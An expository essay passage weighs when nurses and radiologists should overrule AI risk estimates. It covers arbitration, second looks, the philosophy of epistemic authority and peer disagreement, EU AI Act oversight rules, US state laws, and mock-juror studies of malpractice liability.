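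### Why the rule may not suit a ward

The aviation rule works partly because it makes each crew predictable to the other. If each crew independently went against the system in 10% of encounters, exactly one crew would do so in 18% of encounters, and both aircraft would then climb or both would descend. That would be dangerous even if the crew had good reasons for going against the system. The rule also suits a decision that has to be made in seconds by someone who, in the BFU's words, has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

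None of this applies to the nurse with the 2% estimate. When he is deciding whether to call a doctor despite the estimate, nobody else is relying on him to wait, and he usually has a few minutes to check. He has also seen the patient's skin, which gives him a better basis for his decision than the estimate alone.

Hospitals can still borrow the idea of settling some cases beforehand. If a patient is unresponsive and gasping, the nurse should call the emergency team whatever the model's estimate is, and he shouldn't have to work that out at the time.

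### Looking again

When there is time, the obvious response to a disagreement is to check. Suppose that, after allowing for overlap, the risk for the woman with mottled knees is 4%, and the ward calls a doctor at 10%. Among patients like her, a new blood pressure reading would be low in 60% of those who later deteriorate and 10% of those who don't. A low reading would raise her risk to 20%, and a normal one would lower it to about 2%.

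Among 100 such patients, four will deteriorate. Taking the reading first leads to 12 calls and catches between two and three of the four. Calling about everyone would catch all four but take 100 calls. If a low reading were only twice as common in patients who deteriorate as in those who don't, it would raise the risk to 8%. The nurse would then wait whatever the result, so the reading wouldn't help him decide.

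A second look is less useful if it can repeat the original mistake. A badly fitted blood pressure cuff will probably give another wrong reading, and a radiologist who has just dismissed a shadow will probably dismiss it again. It is better to use a different cuff, or ask a colleague who hasn't heard the first opinion.

The best field evidence comes from Aberdeen, where senior readers found 11 more cancers by looking again at mammograms the AI had flagged. At about 30 seconds per reader, each extra cancer took two or three hours of reading to find. The forecasters in Pecos County also did well by asking the store manager for more detail about the funnel cloud he had reported.

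### Calling for help on worry alone

Some hospitals let nurses call a doctor or an emergency team when they are worried about a patient, whatever the risk score. Because either the nurse's worry or the score can trigger a call, this should catch more patients who need help than the score alone, but also produce more false alarms. The size of both increases depends on how worried a nurse has to be before calling.

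By Romero-Brufau and colleagues' figures, nurses would make about 38 calls for each transfer to intensive care if they called at a worry score of 3 or 4, and about 17 if they called only at a score of 4. On a ward that calls a doctor at a 5% risk, only a 4, the top score, would justify a call by itself, and nurses gave that score so rarely that it would add very few calls.

Nurses may also use such a rule less than hospitals expect. In Sebat and colleagues' study, only about 320 of the 4,581 calls to the emergency team were for patients without a high warning score.

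I expect a rule that lets nurses raise an alarm but not cancel one to be safer than a rule that allows both, but the trial evidence can't confirm this. The large Danish trial, which found no clear difference in deaths, let nurses adjust the score up or down. The CONCERN trial reported fewer deaths, but its system passed on nurses' worry automatically, so it doesn't show what happens when nurses have to decide to call.

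### Asking for a reason

A ward could also let nurses override the model only if they record why. The closest experimental evidence comes from Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that it helped to tell people to adjust an estimate only for information that they alone had. However, those people did not have to write down their reasons.

Written reasons also let someone check later which kinds were right. In Aberdeen, senior readers rejected about 700 of the AI's flags because the breast had not changed notably, and about 390 because the marked area looked benign. If 14 of the 700 women turned out to have had cancer (2%), compared with two of the 390 (0.5%), the service would know that "no change" is the weaker reason. It could then require an extra X-ray view before anyone rejected a flag for that reason.

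When staff override the estimate, the reasons they record have to be specific. "Mottled skin on both knees, new since lunch" can be compared with outcomes, but "clinical judgment" is too vague for the ward to learn almost anything from it. A form that takes too long to fill in will discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. A nurse who is calling for help should be able to call first and record the reason afterwards.

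### Reporting outcomes back

People can learn when to overrule a model only if they find out what happened. The hiring managers who made too many exceptions seldom had that chance. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiment got this feedback and went on to beat the model. But the experiment had no group without feedback, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

Feedback is often one-sided. A radiologist who recalls a woman can learn within weeks whether she has cancer, but one who clears her may hear nothing for years. Garnett's audit reports the 128 cancers among women whom the arbiters recalled, but not what happened in the other 4,116 cases. Radiologists who see results only for the women they recall can learn that they recall too many, but not that they clear too many.

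Individuals learn slowly even from complete feedback. In Norway, about 1.3% of the women cleared after discussion were later diagnosed with cancer, so a radiologist who took part in 100 of those decisions would hear of one or two cancers, up to two years afterwards. Those are far too few cases to tell whether she clears women too readily.

Pooling results across a whole ward or screening service helps detect a difference between estimated and actual risk, but even a hospital needs many cases to detect a small one. If patients with mottled knees and a 2% estimate really have a 4% risk, the hospital needs roughly 500 such patients to be reasonably sure of noticing.

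## Who should have the last word?

Even with arbitration, second looks and written reasons, someone must make the final decision. This involves three separate questions: what the nurse should believe about the patient, who may decide whether to call a doctor, and who is responsible for the harm if the decision is wrong. The nurse may think the model's 2% is correct and still have the authority to call a doctor, and the hospital may have to pay compensation for a decision it left entirely to him.

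### Replacing one's own reasons

Some philosophers think people should sometimes let an authority's opinion replace their own reasons rather than add to them. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) calls this *preemption*. For her, someone is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working the matter out yourself. She mentions satellite navigation as a non-human authority, but thinks human authority is stronger because it involves trust between people.

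The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, and the model is right on 27 of them. If the doctor always follows the model, he gets 90 right. If he follows his own judgment in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he gets about 80.

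Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to support the same point. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are otherwise unrelated to the light.

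### Weighing the authority's opinion

Lackey rejects preemption. She thinks an expert's opinion is evidence, to be weighed with whatever else a person knows.

Raz's argument assumes that the person has no other relevant information. Lackey points out that when the person does have such information, some policies do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when you know it is wrong. Suppose the doctor has specific private evidence in six of the 34 disagreements and is right in five of them. If he overrules the model only in those six, he gets 94 questions right instead of 90.

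Preemption also has trouble with absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She says the patient can refuse, because he is more certain that this is too many pills than that the doctor is an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can find the advice absurd only by weighing it against what he already knows.

Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, who can explain their opinions and answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda got it from a colleague and hasn't seen the test results, so she can't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who passes on an AI's diagnosis without looking at the evidence is in the same position.

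### Private and shared evidence again

On the ward, the two views disagree less than they seem to, because the model's estimate is authoritative only about what the record shows. The nurse has good reason to use the model's 2% instead of his own guess about what the woman's pulse and blood pressure mean. But the model has no information about her skin, so he should still take the mottling into account, allowing for any overlap with what the record already shows.

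Zagzebski accepts that a member of the Catholic Church can conclude that the Church is no more likely than he is to be right about a particular matter. She adds that if he concludes this very often, he will have less reason to regard the Church as an authority at all. Similarly, a nurse who thinks he knows better than the model in a third of cases should ask to see both the model's record and his own.

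Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI and sides with weighing. In his account, people should by default defer to a system with a proven record, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- The system shows signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

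The last condition covers the mottled knees, but it allows too many overrides to serve as a ward's rule. Bail judges also had evidence that their algorithm lacked, and most of them overruled it badly. The evidence also has to be strong enough to change the decision. Lange's warning about the opposite mistake is more useful on a ward. He expects that when a system has a good record, people will assume it has already taken their own evidence into account.

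Preemption is more plausible when the person and the model have the same evidence, as when a radiologist and a more accurate AI have only the same mammogram to read. Her reading may still add something, because an AI can be more accurate overall but worse on some kinds of image. The radiologists who could partly distinguish between chest X-rays that eight algorithms treated alike had no extra evidence.

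The radiologist should be wary of rejecting a flag just because it looks absurd. *Preemptive Authority*, which defends preemption, argues that some outrageous expert judgments are true, so outrageousness alone is not a reason to reject a judgment. In London, readers dismissed dozens of AI marks that were on real cancers.

Lackey also worries that people who rely completely on an authority and then stop trusting it will have passed up many chances to gather their own evidence. Nurses who had stopped looking at patients' skin because the model was usually right would be poorly prepared if the hospital withdrew the model.

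### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have also asked what to do when two people disagree and neither is an authority for the other. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out in their heads each person's equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable at such sums in the past, Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer.

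In 2007, Adam Elga proposed that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given beforehand of being right in such a disagreement. Suppose two people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent errors. When they disagree, each should be 50% confident. If one of them instead answers 90% correctly, the other should be only about 31% confident.

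By this standard, the radiologists who contradicted all eight algorithms did nearly as well as the algorithms, since they were right in 46 of 99 disagreements. But even when both sides are right equally often, the decision may be easy if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that disagreement with an equal need not change your mind. If you have judged the evidence correctly, it still supports your view even though the other person has misjudged it. But the person who made the mistake usually feels just as sure, so a hospital can't use "stand firm if you are right" as a rule.

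Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, gives a way to break the tie. People have *personal information* about how well their own minds are working, but they lack it about the other party. If they also have strong grounds for their belief, they can sometimes keep it. A radiologist may know, for example, that she is alert and has checked the image twice. Personal information can also count against her reading. If she is at the end of a night shift and barely glanced at the image, she should give her reading less weight than usual.

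### Can a system that gives no reasons be an equal?

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens brought this debate to medical AI in 2020. They argued that an algorithm may make diagnosis more accurate, but that its opacity makes it hard for a doctor to judge how reliable a particular diagnosis is. They thought this uncertainty could undermine the doctor's authority.

According to some of the work reviewed in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, an algorithm can never be a doctor's equal in a disagreement because it can never adequately justify its reasoning. Two experienced doctors who disagree, by contrast, can explain their reasoning and perhaps find each other's errors.

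Whether that is right depends on what "equal" means. For Elga, an equal is someone you think is as likely as you to be right about the question, and a model that outputs only a number can meet that test. If an equal must also be able to defend an answer, such a model doesn't qualify. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* describes a similar split among philosophers. Some hold that well-tested reliability alone can justify relying on a system, while others think medical authority also requires theoretical understanding.

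The model's reliability is enough for the nurse to give its 2% estimate some weight. Knowing the reasons for the estimate would also help him work out whether he or the model is wrong this time. If he could see that the estimate rests on a blood pressure reading from four hours ago, he would know what to check.

Conversational AI has also weakened the claim that algorithms can't give reasons. It can explain its answer and respond to objections, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The explanation may not describe how the AI reached the answer, but a doctor can still check the facts it cites.

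Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" that avoids deciding whether AI is an equal. The AI gives a second opinion on every case, and a second person comes in only when the AI and the doctor in charge disagree. This saves work if disagreements are rare. But as with any tie-breaker, the second person may repeat the doctor's mistake.

### Arguments for a human veto

A ward could agree that the model is usually right and still let any nurse overrule it. One argument for this is that a nurse may have evidence the model lacks, which he can use only if the rules let him act on it. The best reply is that the ward could add his observations to the model's inputs and let a formula weigh them. That works for common signs, but a form can't list everything a nurse might notice.

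Another argument for giving clinicians the last word is accountability. Patients and their families can ask a doctor or nurse to explain a decision, and can complain if the explanation is poor. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports that most authors it covers expect doctors to remain responsible even for tasks they delegate to AI. The obstetricians and midwives interviewed for *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* also wanted to keep the last word, though they were willing to use AI if it was reliable.

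But a hospital can be accountable without giving its staff a veto. It already answers for its laboratory machines, even though nobody expects a nurse to overrule a potassium result. The analogy is weaker when the decision is whether to visit a patient. If the woman dies, her family will want to know why nobody came that evening, and Matilda would have to give an answer like "the estimate was 2%."

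A veto can also protect patients when the model fails. A nurse's mistake affects his own patients, whereas a faulty software update could lower the risk estimates for every patient in the hospital at once. Lange argues that there would be a case for human control even if nobody cared about responsibility or autonomy, because someone has to notice when a system is making errors or working outside its proper area.

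People are poor at watching for rare failures. If the model fails for one patient in 1,000 and a nurse sees 60 estimates a shift, he will encounter a failure about once every 17 shifts. Automatic checks for impossible readings would catch many of these failures more reliably. But they catch only the failures that someone anticipated, so there is still a reason to let people object.

### Arguments against it

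Overrides are often mistakes, which is the strongest evidence against a veto, but being wrong most of the time doesn't by itself make them harmful. Suppose a nurse calls a doctor about 100 patients whom the model rated low-risk, and 12 of them deteriorate. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, missing those 12 would have been as bad as 108 false alarms. The calls produced only 88, so they were worthwhile.

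By the same arithmetic, people who are nearly always right can still do net harm. The London readers were right about 96% of the women whose AI flags they rejected, which is about 25 correct rejections for each missed cancer. If further tests would have found those cancers, and missing a cancer is more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, rejecting the flags did more harm than good. An override that can only raise an alarm is therefore much easier to defend than one that can cancel an alarm.

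A person can also have a veto but too little time to use it properly. Suppose a doctor has to approve 600 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. She has 48 seconds for each, which is too little to read a patient's record, but her name goes on every decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

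Defenders of the veto can reply that the doctor should keep it and get more time. They have a point, but the extra time may cost more than the AI saves. A hospital that can't afford that time would be more honest if it let the AI decide and accepted responsibility for the decisions itself.

In some settings, even a well-informed veto is dangerous. Pilots have to follow their collision-avoidance system because the crew of the other aircraft is relying on them to do so.

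### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a human override for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14 of the Act, the supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation".

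These duties fall on the supplier. Article 14 doesn't specify when a nurse should override the model or require his overrides to improve on the model's decisions. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This makes it harder to defend a veto that staff can't use in practice. The doctor with 48 seconds per patient has the authority to object, but arguably not the support.

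The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the law. Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion, although people make both. A supplier also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It can redesign the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse looks after.

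None of these requirements applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI medical devices remain within the high-risk rules, so the later date probably applies to a ward's risk model.

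Another law firm, Cooley, says that a type of system already lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new obligations until its design changes significantly.

### Laws in three US states

Several US states have passed laws about AI and clinicians that impose narrow duties. California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, covers health insurers. Under it, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

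Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. They must review all the records the AI creates, following the Texas Medical Board's standards, and tell patients they use it. An Illinois law passed the same year requires licensed therapists to review and approve any treatment plan an AI produces. They may not let the AI make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy with clients.

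All three laws keep a professional in charge, but none specifies what that professional should do when the AI's estimate contradicts their judgment. What clinicians do may depend more on what they expect to happen if a patient sues.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after delayed treatment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed case.

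| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors judged it more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. Some of that harshness may be reasonable, since a flag is a warning that the radiologist could have checked. Hindsight probably contributes too. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality on an X-ray once someone has pointed it out to them, and an AI's mark points it out in advance.

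These results give radiologists an incentive to accept an AI's flags. No one would sue the London readers over a correct rejection, but each of the 93 flags they rejected for women with cancer could lead to a lawsuit in which the AI's mark was evidence against the reader. A radiologist worried about being sued would therefore recall many more healthy women.

When the AI finds nothing, the incentive is less clear. A radiologist who also finds nothing has some legal protection, which could encourage her to look less carefully. But she has little legal reason to ignore her own suspicion, because an unnecessary test is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Fear of liability therefore favours the rule that lets either the person or the AI raise the alarm, which produced the most false alarms in the earlier example.

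Brown University reports that jurors became more sympathetic to radiologists who disagreed with an AI when they learned how often it was wrong. In London, about 88% of the women the AI flagged had no cancer, and a jury that knew this might be less likely to blame a radiologist for rejecting a flag.

The order of work also seems to affect whether people blame the radiologist. In a follow-up experiment with 282 people, 75% found fault with a radiologist who had read a brain scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Two readings take longer, and a hospital could adopt them for legal protection even if they didn't improve accuracy.

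### Following advice about treatment

Jurors also seem to give doctors credit for agreeing with an AI about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

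Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public | German doctors | German public |
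|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The fairest comparisons are between doctors who gave the same dose. The AI's agreement raised the US public's rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. German doctors rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Their difference for the standard dose was smaller and could be due to chance. The German public's difference for the nonstandard dose could also be due to chance.

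The effects are modest, and they come from people reading a short story alone, without lawyers, opposing experts or other jurors. The patient came to harm in every version of the story, so the ratings can't show how often following the AI would prevent harm.

The experiment varied the advice and the doctor's decision but not the reason for it, so it can't show whether a specific reason, written down at the time, would protect a clinician who overruled an AI. A nurse would most want to know this before relying on what he had seen.
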